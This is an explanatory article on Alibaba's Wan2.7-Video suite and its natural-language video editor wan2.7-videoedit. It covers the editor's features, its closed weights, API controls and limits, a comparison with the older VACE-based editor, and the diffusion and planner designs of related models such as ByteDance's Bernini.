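# Natural-language video editing in Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video

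## What is Wan2.7-Video, and what does its editing model do?

Wan2.7-Video is a set of four AI video models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in April 2026. Three make new clips. The fourth, wan2.7-videoedit ("the editor" for short), changes an existing clip as the user directs in ordinary language. In an example from *Wan 2.7*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to the editor, the user supplies a clip of a character with a horse's head, a picture of a sweater, and a one-sentence request that the character wear "the striped sweater from the image". The editor returns a new version of the clip in which the character wears the sweater.

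Every request needs a source video, which is the clip the user wants changed. The instruction is a sentence describing what to change and often what to keep. The user can also add reference images showing a garment, object or person they want in the clip, but many edits need only the source video and an instruction.

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which develops the Wan models, announced the suite on 3 April 2026, according to gmt8press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model*. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference*, the manual for developers who call the editor from their own software, has the same date. Alibaba Cloud (2026) had launched Wan2.7-Image, a related model for still images, two days earlier.

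The four video models differ in what the user starts from:

- wan2.7-t2v makes a clip from text.
- wan2.7-i2v makes a clip from a still image, or continues an existing clip.
- wan2.7-r2v makes a clip around people or objects shown in reference material, and keeps them recognisable from scene to scene.
- wan2.7-videoedit changes a source video.

Alibaba offers the Wan2.7-Video models through Model Studio (its cloud service for renting AI models) and the Wan website, with integration into its Qwen app, according to Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*. The editing model's catalogue page, Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-videoedit*, lists prices for the Beijing, Singapore and Tokyo regions.

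Alibaba Cloud's announcement presented the suite as an answer to the high cost of traditional post-production, and said that creators could "modify any video dimension" by instruction, including actions, dialogue, appearance, scenes, styles and shooting methods. The guide gives sample instructions for adding a square of chocolate to a cup, removing a train, turning a cat into a dog, covering a riverbank's trees with snow, moving a woman to a gym and redrawing whole clips as watercolours. Other examples would normally require a filmmaker to shoot the scene again, such as making a man drink a spoonful of soup, a girl start to cry, two girls speak different lines or the camera circle a person. gmt8press also lists edits closer to repair work, such as colouring black-and-white footage and changing the focus.

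All of these are Alibaba's own demonstrations. They establish what the company offers, and say nothing about how often an edit comes out right.

### How a diffusion model makes a video, and why editing is different

The published Wan models are diffusion models, which produce a video by removing noise. Raw video is too large to process this way, so one network first compresses it into a latent, a much smaller block of numbers that a matching network can turn back into frames. One of the open Wan2.2 models shrinks video by a factor of 16 in both height and width and 4 in duration, according to Wan-AI's official documentation page *Wan2.2-Animate-14B* (2025). A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels therefore becomes a grid of 80 by 45 positions, and each grid represents about four frames.

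During training, developers add random noise to the latents of real videos and train a network to predict how to remove it. To make a new video, the system starts from a latent of pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The network also receives the user's text, converted to numbers, at every step, so the noise becomes a cat for one prompt and a dog for another. Broad layout and movement tend to emerge in the early steps and fine texture in the late ones. Alibaba built some Wan2.2 models around that difference, with separate "expert" networks for noisier and less noisy inputs, as *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains.

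Judging how much of this applies to Wan2.7 requires some inference. *Wan* (Team Wan, 2025) is a long technical report on the open models, but Alibaba has published little comparable detail about Wan2.7. The launch announcement has one sentence on the subject, which describes the suite as "trained on aligned video edits" and having a "novel end-to-end architecture". The editor is by far most likely a diffusion model, since the related models Alibaba has published are diffusion models, but Alibaba has not described the editor's internals.

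Editing a clip gives a video model much less freedom than generating one. Thousands of different clips would satisfy the prompt "a woman walks beside a river". An editing model also receives the source video, and most of its output should match that video. If the instruction is to add snow to the trees, the woman, the river and the walk should stay the same. Preservation is the degree to which everything the instruction did not mention stays unchanged. Users evidently have to ask for it, since six of the sample instructions in Alibaba's guide contain the words "Keep everything else the same".

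Following the instruction and preserving the rest of the video can conflict. An editor that returned the source video unchanged would preserve everything but be useless, while one that redrew the scene from scratch could follow the instruction but fail to preserve the woman. *CoVEBench* (2026), a test of ten video editing models on complex instructions, found "a clear trade-off" of this sort. Some models that were relatively good at carrying out edits were worse at leaving the rest of the video alone.

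Preservation is easier to define for some edits than for others. Changing a sweater or the season is an aligned edit, because the layout and timing of the frames stay the same, so one can compare the output with the source point by point. Making the man drink his soup or the camera circle him is a non-aligned edit, because the frames no longer correspond and the model has to generate movements or views that nobody filmed. Alibaba does not explain its phrase "aligned video edits", which may refer to training on matched pairs of clips from before and after an edit.

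The editor can also use a source video only for its motion, camera path, or special effects, keeping almost nothing else visible in it. For example, a user can supply a clip of someone dancing and a picture of another person, and ask for the second person to perform the same dance. Alibaba calls this replication and sells it as part of the same model.

### The Wan models before 2.7

Wan, short for Tongyi Wanxiang, is Alibaba's family of image and video models. It became widely known through open releases. On 26 February 2025, Alibaba released four Wan2.1 models for anyone to download, two working from text and two from images, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Open Sources its AI Models for Video Generation* (2025). Wan2.2 followed in July 2025, also as a free download. Wan-AI lists two more specialised models added that August and September, one that drives a video from an audio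 track and another that animates a character or replaces one in existing footage. Wan2.5 came next, then Wan2.6 in December 2025.

The table below lists the main text-to-video model of each version, from Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 catalogue, *Video generation and editing models*. The last column is based on Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), an article on Alibaba's changing release policy.

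| Version | Sound | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | No | 5 seconds | 720p | Open |
| Wan2.2 | No | 5 seconds | 1080p | Open |
| Wan2.5 | Yes | 10 seconds | 1080p | Closed |
| Wan2.6 | Yes | 15 seconds | 1080p | Closed |
| Wan2.7 | Yes | 15 seconds | 1080p | Closed |

Wan2.7 adds nothing to Wan2.6 on these measures, but its editor is the only one of its four models without a direct predecessor in Wan2.6. The catalogue lists text, image and reference models under Wan2.6 but no editing model. The only general-purpose editor before wan2.7-videoedit dates back to Wan2.1.

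That older editor, wan2.1-vace-plus, is named after VACE, a system for making and editing video that Jiang, Han and colleagues developed at Tongyi Lab (*VACE*, 2025). It is more technical to use. According to Alibaba Cloud's *General video editing*, the user has to choose one of five functions: combining reference images, repainting a video, editing a local area, extending a clip in time, or expanding the frame. To repaint a video, the user must also choose what to keep from the source, such as body movements with or without facial expressions, the depth of the scene, or a sketch of its outlines. The result is silent, 720p and at most five seconds long.

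With wan2.7-videoedit, the instruction replaces most of those settings, and the output can be 1080p and up to ten seconds long. Alibaba Cloud recommends the newer model and calls it simpler to use. However, the April catalogue still directs users to wan2.1-vace-plus for expanding the frame and for local editing, where the user marks the region to change with a mask. The new editor can also make local changes, but the user has to describe the location in words.

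Alibaba has since released newer video models, among them Wan3.0, whose formal launch on 24 August 2026 财经网's *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0上线* (2026) reported.

### Are the weights open?

A model's weights are the internal numbers set during training. Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines and modify it, but people can use a closed model only through its maker or a company that resells access.

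Several websites describe Wan2.7 as open. PonPon's *WAN 2.7* says that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use, and that its weights are available on GitHub in a project with more than 15,000 stars. But it also says that open weights follow four to eight weeks after a cloud launch, which would mean that they were not available yet. Miraflow AI calls Wan 2.7 the latest version of Alibaba's "open-source AI video generation model".

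Alibaba's own statements do not support this. The launch announcement directs people to Model Studio, the Wan website and the Qwen app, all run by Alibaba, and offers no download. When Alibaba does release weights, it advertises them. In another post that April, Alibaba Cloud announced the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B "with open weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope", two sites that host downloadable models. The same post introduces Wan2.7-Video only as a suite of four models.

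Wan2.7-Video's weights do not appear to be publicly available. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan* page on GitHub, the model family's home there, held four projects in June 2026. One is a set of tools that lets AI agents call Wan's services, and another is a copy of a general software library for diffusion models. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, lists GitHub projects for Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, which account for the other two. On Hugging Face, Runpod found official weights up to Wan2.2 but none for 2.5, 2.6 or 2.7. Runpod rents out processors for running downloaded models, so it would have gained from an open release and had no obvious reason to deny one. *CoVEBench* also counts Wan2.7 as one of two closed models among the ten it tested.

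So the weights are closed, and the Apache 2.0 claim is wrong. It probably comes from Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, which do have that licence. PonPon's star count also looks like that of an older project, since Atlas Cloud puts Wan2.2 alone at about 17,000 stars. The prediction of an open release after four to eight weeks was also wrong. In August, four months after the launch, Atlas Cloud still listed Wan2.2 as the newest open version.

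The decision fits a wider change at Alibaba. Jordamøn traces it to September 2025, when the company first withheld the weights of a major language model, and connects it to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. More than 100 developers backed a request on GitHub to know whether Alibaba would release the Wan2.5 weights, but it had not done so by April 2026. Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, reports that analysts similarly see the change as a response to pressure on Alibaba's e-commerce profits. Alibaba told the press that it had not given up on open models and would release more, including smaller ones.

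Alibaba has partly kept to that. It released the weights of Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B on 7 August 2026 (NVIDIA, *Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B*, 2026). Atlas Cloud notes that Wan3.0 had entered public testing as a closed model the day before, and suggests that Alibaba now sells its main video generators and gives away specialist models for animating characters.

Because the weights are closed, users have to send every source video to a hosted service, and outside researchers can study the editor only by sending it clips and examining the results. Anyone who wants to run a Wan model on their own machine has to use the 2.2 generation or earlier, with some loss of quality. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested how well twelve video generators predict what happens next in a scene. It placed the closed Wan2.6 somewhere between second and sixth and the open Wan2.2 between seventh and twelfth. The benchmark tested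 generation, so the gap in editing may be larger or smaller.

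## How is an edit requested, and what are the limits?

Developers request edits through an API, an interface that lets one program send tasks to another. Alibaba Cloud's *万相2.7-视频编辑API参考* is the current Chinese-language manual for the editor's API. It gives the example of a user who has a five-second clip of a girl and a picture of some clothes, and wants the girl to wear them.

### One request from start to finish

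The user's program first sends Alibaba a short message containing the model's name, the instruction, and the locations of the source video and the reference image. In the example in Alibaba Cloud's English guide, the instruction is "Replace the girl's clothes in the video with the clothes from the image", and the message sets the output to 720P. Because the message gives only the video's location, the user has to put the video online or upload it to Alibaba's storage beforehand. An API key, which works like a password, identifies the account. The request fails unless the key, the server address and the model all belong to the same region.

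Alibaba's server returns a task ID instead of a video because the edit takes minutes. The program then polls the server, repeatedly checking whether the task has finished. Alibaba suggests checking every 15 seconds. The status is "pending" while the task is in the queue, "running" during the edit, and finally "succeeded" or "failed". Resending the request creates a second task, so it is better to wait. Alibaba supplies Python and Java software that does the polling, so a developer can write the whole exchange as one command.

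A successful response contains a link to the finished video. Alibaba deletes the file and invalidates the task ID after 24 hours. A user who has not downloaded the video by then has to run the edit again, and the new result will probably differ.

Alibaba Cloud screens instructions, reference images and finished videos, and can reject a request over its content. Two of its error codes cover suspected infringement of intellectual property and failed content inspection. Because finished videos are screened too, a request can fail after the edit is complete, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't charge for failed requests.

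### How long does an edit take?

Alibaba says an edit usually takes one to five minutes. In the manual's sample response for the clothes example, the task waited ten seconds in the queue and then ran for 3 minutes 44 seconds. The source video and the output were both 5.02 seconds long.

Another sample task in Alibaba Cloud's manual has the same instruction and a 5.04-second clip, also at 720P, but ran for about ten and a half minutes. Alibaba warns that times depend on the number of queued tasks and the state of the service. This task waited only 11 seconds before it started running, so the queue does not explain the long run.

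The samples are weak evidence. Alibaba Cloud's English manual of 3 April shows the faster response with exactly the same times but a different instruction, to turn a scene into claymation, so at least one of the two manuals attaches those times to the wrong edit. *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, Alibaba Cloud's manual for the reference-to-video model wan2.7-r2v, also gives one to five minutes as the normal time, but two of its samples, each with a ten-second output, took about 7 and 17 minutes.

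Three of these four samples took longer than five minutes. All four date from April 2026, the month of the launch, and the service may have become faster since. Anyone who needs an edit by a deadline should probably still allow ten minutes or more.

### What the user can control

The clothes example leaves most of the available settings alone. The full set is:

| Control | Accepted values | If the user leaves it out |
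|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Up to 5,000 characters, in Chinese or English | No default |
| Negative prompt | Up to 500 characters | None |
| Reference images | Up to four | None |
| Resolution | 720P or 1080P | 1080P |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 4:3 or 3:4 | Close to the source video's |
| Duration | A whole number of seconds from 2 to 10 | Full length of the source video |
| Audio setting | auto or origin | auto |
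| Prompt rewriting | On or off | On |
| Watermark | On or off | Off |
| Seed | 0 to 2,147,483,647 | Random |

An instruction can be up to 5,000 characters long, or roughly 800 words of English, far more than any of Alibaba's one- or two-sentence samples needs. The system cuts off anything beyond the limit, so a very long instruction could lose a final request, such as one to keep the background unchanged. Alibaba marks the instruction as optional but does not explain what the editor does with a clip without an instruction.

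The **negative prompt** describes what should not appear in the output. Alibaba's example lists common faults, including low resolution, extra fingers and bad proportions. The negative prompt seems better suited to discouraging faults like these than to protecting parts of the source video. To protect those parts, Alibaba's samples put "Keep everything else the same" in the main instruction.

An edit can use up to four **reference images**, up from three at launch. Each image can be up to 20 MB and must measure between 240 and 8,000 pixels on each side. The editor does not accept PNG files with transparent areas, so a cut-out garment needs a solid background. With several images, the user has to make clear which is which. For wan2.7-r2v, Alibaba Cloud tells users to write "Image 1", "Image 2" and so on, following the order of the files. The editor's manual has no such rule, so it is probably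 safer to describe what each picture shows, as in "the hat from the reference image".

**Resolution and aspect ratio.** The resolution setting controls the approximate number of pixels in each frame. A 720P output is 1,280 by 720 pixels in widescreen, but 960 by 960 as a square. The default, 1080P, has 2.25 times as many pixels and costs more. The user can request a different shape from the source video's, but Alibaba does not say whether the editor crops the picture, squeezes it or fills in new scenery at the sides. Someone turning a widescreen clip into a vertical one should test this first.

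The duration setting can only shorten a clip. If a user sets it to five seconds for an eight-second clip, the editor works on the first five seconds and drops the rest. The user has to do any other trimming, such as selecting a section from the middle, before uploading.

When the audio setting is "origin", the output always keeps the source video's sound. With "auto", the editor may generate a new soundtrack if the instruction describes sound, and otherwise it may keep the original. According to the April English manual, the original sound would stay unless the instruction described sound, but the current Chinese wording uses "may" in both cases. "Origin" is therefore the safer choice for changing only the picture, while making a character speak a different line requires "auto".

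**Prompt rewriting.** A language model rewrites the instruction before the editor uses it. Alibaba says this clearly improves results for short instructions but takes extra time. The response includes the original instruction, but the manual lists no field for the rewritten one, so the user does not see it. If an edit changes something nobody asked for, the rewriting may be the cause, and the user can check by turning the setting off and trying again. For the repainting function of the older wan2.1-vace-plus, Alibaba Cloud recommends turning rewriting off when the text does not match the source video, because the model may misinterpret the request. It gives no such advice for the new editor and leaves rewriting on in the sample code.

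The **seed** is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes. In a diffusion model, these include the noise it starts from. Repeating a request with the same seed makes a similar result more likely, but Alibaba warns that results may still vary. This makes small corrections difficult. Suppose the girl's new jacket looks right except for the collar. The user can add a phrase about the collar and keep the seed, but the next version may have a different jacket. The user could instead submit the finished video as a new source video and ask for a change to the collar alone, but that means paying for a second edit, which could also alter the rest of the picture.

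### Limits on the source video, and longer scenes

Each request takes one source video, which must be an MP4 or MOV file between 2 and 10 seconds long and no larger than 100 MB. Its width and height must each be between 240 and 4,096 pixels, and neither side can be more than eight times as long as the other. The output is always an MP4 file in H.264, a widely used form of video compression. Alibaba Cloud says the output runs at 30 frames per second.

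Most phone clips will meet these conditions. A ten-second clip of 100 MB has a bitrate of 80 megabits per second, so lightly compressed footage from a professional camera may need compressing before upload. The editor accepts 4K video, but its widescreen output is at most 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a quarter of the pixels in a 4K frame. Films usually run at 24 frames per second, so an edited shot would presumably need converting before it could go back into the film. These losses affect the whole picture, including the parts the instruction said to keep.

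The ten-second limit matters most for longer scenes. A one-minute scene has to be split into at least six pieces, each edited in a separate request that isn't linked to the earlier ones. If the instruction is to give an actor a striped sweater, the model has to generate the width of the stripes, the folds of the sleeves and the light on the wool anew for each piece. Differences too small to notice within one piece could show as a jump where two pieces meet.

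Alibaba has no documented method for avoiding this, but the controls allow a few precautions. The user can send the same reference image, instruction and seed with every piece. A still from the first finished piece could also serve as a reference image for the others, since it shows the sweater on the actor in the right light. Dividing the scene at existing cuts between camera angles should help, because viewers expect the picture to change there. A single unbroken shot of 30 seconds is the hardest case because it has no cuts. If the edit does not affect the sound, the simplest course is to join the silent pieces and lay the original soundtrack over them.

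The two-second minimum causes a smaller problem. If a user cuts a 61-second scene into ten-second pieces, the last piece is one second long, which is too short to edit, so the user has to divide the scene more evenly. Users should be able to send many pieces at once, because Alibaba Cloud allows 300 requests a minute.

Alibaba directs users who want to continue a clip to wan2.7-i2v, the image-to-video model. That model generates what happens next, so it does not help users who want to edit a long scene they already have.

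The newer Wan3.0 doubled the longest generated clip from 15 to 30 seconds, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents*. For editing, however, the user supplies the footage as reference video. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan3.0 Video Generation* limits reference video to 15 seconds in total, so a one-minute scene would still have to be split into four pieces.

### What the launch statement promised for the whole suite

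The editor has more restrictions than Alibaba's launch announcement suggests. Alibaba Cloud advertised videos of 2 to 15 seconds, audio as an input, and consistent looks and voices for up to five characters, but these claims describe Wan2.7-Video as a whole rather than the editor.

The editor is limited to ten seconds of video. The limit for wan2.7-r2v is also ten seconds when the user supplies a reference video, and 15 seconds otherwise.

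The editor also has no audio input. Its catalogue page lists text, images and video as inputs, while Alibaba Cloud's page for a June 2026 version of wan2.7-r2v also lists audio. In that model, a user can attach a voice recording of one to ten seconds to a character. The recording sets only how the voice sounds, and the words come from the prompt. In the editor, the only sound a user can supply is the source video's soundtrack. Alibaba's announcement also mentioned using an audio clip to change the weather in a scene, but neither model's manual describes a way to do this. The editor can change the weather only through a written request.

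The five characters also appear to come from wan2.7-r2v, which accepts up to five reference images and videos, each showing one character. The editor takes one source video and up to four images, and Alibaba doesn't say how many people it can keep recognisable. One of the guide's samples uses a clip of five people, but only their movements are carried over to the new scene, which shows five people playing music at a street stall.

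The announcement does match the editor's documentation on other points, including 720P and 1080P output and the use of written instructions to change actions, dialogue, scenes and camera work.

### What changes without functions and masks

Users of the older editor, wan2.1-vace-plus, choose a function, and that choice determines which other settings apply. The new editor has no function setting, so the instruction alone determines whether it removes an object, repaints the scene or moves the camera. The table compares the new editor with the older model's functions for repainting and local editing.

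| | wan2.1-vace-plus | wan2.7-videoedit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the kind of edit | Named function | Instruction |
| Choosing the area to change | Mask (local editing only) | Instruction |
| Longest instruction | 800 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Reference images | One | Four |
| Largest source file | 50 MB | 100 MB |
| Stated processing time | 5 to 10 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |

The two models also need different kinds of text. For the older one, the user describes the finished video. Its manual, Alibaba Cloud's *Wan - video editing (2.1)*, includes a local editing sample that describes a French cafe in which "a lion in a suit elegantly sips coffee", as well as the decor and lighting. For the new one, the user can simply name the change, as in "Change the cat to a dog". This is easier to write and avoids the risk of misdescribing the unchanged parts of the scene.

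A mask is a black-and-white picture laid over a frame. The older editor changes the white area and leaves the black area unchanged. The user normally draws a mask for only one frame, and the system follows the marked object through the rest of the clip. Other settings control how far the mask extends beyond the object, and whether the mask follows the object's outline closely or surrounds the object with a polygon or rectangle. For complete control, the user can supply a mask video that marks the area in every frame.

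Words mark an area less exactly than a mask does. If a table has six identical glasses on it, a mask can pick out one of them. With an instruction, the user has to write something like "the third glass from the left", which stops being true if the camera moves round the table. Words also cannot set a firm boundary. The editor may follow "keep everything else the same" imperfectly, so the user has to check the whole frame afterwards. The older editor's repainting function also has a strength setting, from 0 to 1, for how closely the output follows the source video's movement and composition, but the new editor has no equivalent.

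Many edits, however, do not fit inside a mask. Removing a train also means removing its shadow and its reflection in a window, and a user who masks only the train may leave both behind. Adding snow changes the entire picture. If an edit makes a man lift a spoon to his mouth, his arm moves through areas it never occupied in the source video, so a mask that follows the original arm would be in the wrong place. For changes like these, a written instruction is more practical as well as quicker.

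Users can recover some of the lost precision after an aligned edit, in which the output still matches the source frame by frame. In ordinary editing software, they can place the output over the source video, keep only the new sweater and let the original show everywhere else. They may first have to match the two files' size and frame rate. This does not work for a non-aligned edit, because the person or the camera has moved and the frames no longer line up. Someone who needs the model itself to enforce a strict boundary still has to use wan2.1-vace-plus, which limits them to five seconds of silent 720P video.

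## How can a model edit a video from a written instruction?

Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement mentions "aligned video edits" and an "end-to-end architecture" but gives no other details of how the editor works. "End-to-end" normally means that developers train a single system to turn the inputs into the finished video, instead of chaining together one tool that finds the sweater and another that repaints it. That would fit most of the recent designs described below. Alibaba Cloud's catalogue page for the editor does not give the model's size or design.

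There does not seem to be a technical report on Wan2.7-Video. Alibaba's Wan Team published one on the sister model for still images, Wan2.7-Image, called *Wan-Image* (2026), in the same month that the video suite came out. *Bernini* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, describes an editing model of the same name and compares it with Wan2.7. It cites the same reference for Wan2.7 as for the open Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, so the model's developers probably found nothing newer either.

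The best available guide is therefore published work on closely related models. It shows how a model like wan2.7-videoedit could work, but Alibaba may have done any of it differently.

### Flow matching

According to *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025), the open model Wan2.1-14B has three main parts: the compression network, a text encoder for the prompt, and a transformer that does the denoising. A transformer splits its input into small pieces called tokens and repeatedly compares them with one another, a process known as attention.

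Wan's developers train the transformer by a method called flow matching. Call the latent of a real clip z, and a block of random noise of the same size ε. For each training example, the system picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant velocity:

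v = ε − z

The network, u, receives the noisy latent zₜ, the time t and a set of conditions c, such as the text. It has to predict the velocity. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E‖u(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z)‖²

*FlowMimic* (2026) describes Wan2.1's training with this formula for the mixture. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) gives the full loss in an equivalent form with time reversed, so that 0 is noise and 1 is the clip.

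Suppose one of the numbers in a clip's latent is 0.8 and the matching noise is −0.4. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.2, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. To make a video, the system starts from the noise and works backwards, subtracting a fraction of the predicted velocity at each step. With 40 equal steps and a perfect prediction, each step adds 0.03, so the number rises from −0.4 to 0.8.

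Real predictions are imperfect because many clips could have produced the same noisy latent. The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them. Near the start, that average is blurry, so the system takes a small step and predicts again from the slightly cleaner result.

For editing, the most important part of the formula is c. If the only condition is the text "a girl in a striped sweater", the average covers many different girls and rooms. Adding the source video to c leaves only one girl and one room that fit, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the sweater. Developers can therefore turn a video generator into an editor without changing the loss, by adding the source video to the conditions and using the edited clip as z.

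### How many tokens are in a five-second clip?

Take a five-second widescreen clip at 720p and 16 frames per second, which is 81 frames if one counts the frame at each end. Wan2.1's compression network shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, except that it leaves the first frame on its own. It stores 16 numbers at each position of the result:

- **Time:** 1 + 80/4 = 21
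- **Height:** 720/8 = 90
- **Width:** 1,280/8 = 160

The latent has 21 × 90 × 160 = 302,400 positions and about 4.8 million numbers, compared with 224 million colour values in the original frames. The transformer then groups the positions into two-by-two squares, so the clip becomes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. Each token represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, except for the first frame's tokens.

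Processing a sequence that long takes a lot of computation. If every token is compared with every other, one layer of attention makes about 5.7 billion comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the length. The longest clip the editor accepts, ten seconds, would come to about 330,000 tokens at 1080p with this compression, even at 16 frames per second. Alibaba has not said how the editor handles sequences this long. It may compress more heavily, as one of the open Wan2.2 models does, or work at a lower resolution and enlarge the result. Wan2.7-Image has a separate refiner that enlarges its pictures.

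Compression also limits how well an editor can preserve the rest of a video, because it loses some detail. *Wan-Image* reports a test in which several such networks compressed and restored 5,000 still images. The network from Wan2.2 scored 33.7 decibels, equivalent to a typical error of about 5 levels on the usual 0–255 colour scale. The newer one for Wan2.7-Image scored 35.4 decibels, or about 4 levels. Errors of that size are hard to see on a plain wall, but small lettering and fine textures can blur. If the editor works on latents, even a perfect edit would slightly alter pixels the user wanted unchanged.

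### Context frames and masks

There are several ways to give the transformer the source video. Alibaba's own published method is VACE, the system behind the older editor wan2.1-vace-plus. Jiang and colleagues reduce every task to a text prompt, a sequence of context frames, and a sequence of masks the same size as those frames. In the masks, 1 marks pixels to generate and 0 marks pixels to keep. The combination of frames and masks tells the model what kind of job it has:

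| Task | Context frames | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Make a clip from text | Blank | All 1 |
| Make a clip from reference images | The images, then blank frames | 0 for the images, 1 for the rest |
| Change a whole video | The source video, or a sketch, depth map or pose track | All 1 |
| Change one area | The source video | 1 inside the area, 0 outside |

If an edit changed a girl's sweater, the mask would be 1 over the sweater and 0 elsewhere. VACE multiplies the frames by the mask to get a video of only the area to change, and by one minus the mask to get a video of only what should stay. Jiang and colleagues call these the reactive and inactive frames. They considered the separation essential for training because without it the model would receive ordinary footage mixed with control signals such as depth maps.

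VACE compresses both videos, stacks them with the mask, and converts the stack into context tokens. In the simpler version, VACE adds each context token to the noisy token for the same place and time, and developers retrain the whole transformer. In the other version, they freeze the original transformer and train copies of some of its blocks. The copies process the context tokens and add their output to the original transformer's. Jiang and colleagues found that this version learned faster. Developers can also attach it to an existing generator or remove it.

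Adding tokens together means the source video does not lengthen the sequence. It also suits aligned edits, because each piece of the source is already in the right place for the output. It seems less natural for non-aligned edits. If a man has to lift a spoon to his mouth, the source tokens around his mouth show neither the spoon nor his hand, so the transformer has to bring both over from elsewhere in the frame.

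### Source and target in one sequence

A newer approach puts the source tokens and the noisy target tokens in one long sequence. Attention can then compare any part of the output with any part of the source. When the model generates the hand near the man's mouth, it can use the tokens that show the same hand resting on the table.

In *Unified In-Context Video Editing*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) present UNIC, a system of this kind developed at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the video company Kuaishou. They argue that earlier editors often needed an extra module for each task, while others relied on inversion, in which the system works backwards from the source video to noise that would reproduce it, then generates again with a new prompt. Both approaches make it hard to combine different kinds of edit in one model. UNIC uses a shared sequence, so it can handle a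 new kind of input by adding tokens.

Wan2.7-Image handles source pictures in a similar way. According to *Wan-Image*, the transformer receives clean tokens from the input image as well as the noisy tokens of the output. The developers set the time value for the clean tokens to zero, the value for a noise-free latent, so that the model uses them as a fixed reference instead of denoising them. This helps it keep fine details. The method would be a natural choice for the video editor too, since Alibaba was using it in an editing model with the same version number.

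The drawback is the extra computation. A five-second source and a five-second target together have 151,200 tokens, which require about 22.9 billion comparisons per layer, four times as many as the target alone. For Bernini, ByteDance's engineers had to rework their training software to raise the maximum sequence length from 100,000 tokens to 440,000.

### Why add a multimodal language model?

Wan2.1's text encoder processes only the prompt, not the video, so it encodes "remove the cup she isn't holding" without any information about which cup that is. The transformer has to identify the cup while generating the video. Liang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoT-Edit* that text alone often leaves the target ambiguous in complex scenes and leads to physically implausible results. In their method, a multimodal language model, which takes in images and video as well as text, first reasons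 about the request and plans the edit.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes editing as reading, modifying and writing. A model first has to identify the people, objects, movements and stretch of time that the instruction refers to, then change only those. An edit can look convincing and still be wrong, for instance if it changes the right person in the wrong part of the clip. In UniVideo and Omni-Video, two systems the survey covers, a multimodal language model interprets the instruction and passes the result to a diffusion model, which produces the video.

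Alibaba has done the same for still images. Wan2.7-Image combines a "planner", which started out as one of Alibaba's Qwen-VL language models, with a "visualizer", a diffusion transformer. A separate language model, the prompt enhancer, first rewrites the user's request. For edits based on reference pictures, it lists what should stay the same under "common" and what should change under "difference". For the sweater, the "common" list might cover the girl's face, her pose and the room. The rewriting takes about a second with a small language model, or longer with a larger one that reasons before it answers.

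wan2.7-videoedit rewrites instructions too. Whether it makes similar lists is unknown, and so is whether it has a planner. But Alibaba had built a planner into its image model by April 2026, and several other groups had done so for video, so it is more likely than not that the editor contains a multimodal language model in some form.

### Bernini, step by step

Bernini is the most useful of these related models for understanding Wan2.7's editor, because ByteDance built it partly from Alibaba's work. Its planner is the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its renderer, which produces the video, is Wan2.2-A14B. Alibaba released the weights of both. The renderer has 27 billion parameters and uses 14 billion at a time, according to *Mixture of Video Experts*. In ByteDance's tests, people preferred Bernini's edits about as often as Wan2.7's. This shows that an open Wan generator can be made into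 a competitive editor, though Alibaba may have built Wan2.7's editor differently.

An edit goes through these steps:

1. Another language model rewrites the user's instruction in more detail.
2. The planner receives the instruction and the source video, along with a row of blank tokens that stand for the edited video.
3. It fills in the blanks over 25 rounds. The finished row is the plan.
4. The planner processes the instruction, source and plan together, and a small connecting network converts the result into a form the renderer can use.
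5. The renderer starts from noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the plan, the text and the compressed source video.
6. The compression network turns the finished latent back into frames.

The plan consists of embeddings rather than words. These are lists of numbers that the planner's vision system normally uses to represent what is in a picture. An embedding can represent a new robotic dog on the left, but not the exact scratches on its metal. *Bernini* is based on the idea that a fairly small number of embeddings can specify a whole scene, while the compressed source video supplies the fine detail. ByteDance first trained the planner on video with only two frames per second and a height of 256 pixels, so its plans probably specify what appears better than how it moves.

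The planner fills in the blanks slowly at first. After n of K rounds, the share of tokens still blank is cos(π/2 × n/K). With 25 rounds, 68% are still blank after round 13 and 31% after round 20. The early tokens determine the main features of the scene, and the planner can use them to fill in the rest. Filling in all the tokens takes almost no time compared with rendering.

ByteDance trained the planner on the same task, hiding some of the target tokens for it to restore. On average, it hid 82% of them for generating an image from text and 93% for video editing. An edited video is so similar to its source that the planner could otherwise have guessed the hidden tokens from the visible ones without considering the instruction.

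ByteDance trained the planner and the renderer separately, then the connecting network, and finally the whole system for a short time. This order is meant to preserve each part's existing abilities. The developers then removed parts of the system to test what the planner contributes. Without the plan, the model failed to replace a robot with a robotic dog, and it left out the birds requested in an instruction for an ink-wash style. Removing the language model as well made the results even worse. This evidence is thin because it consists of a few example clips without any scores.

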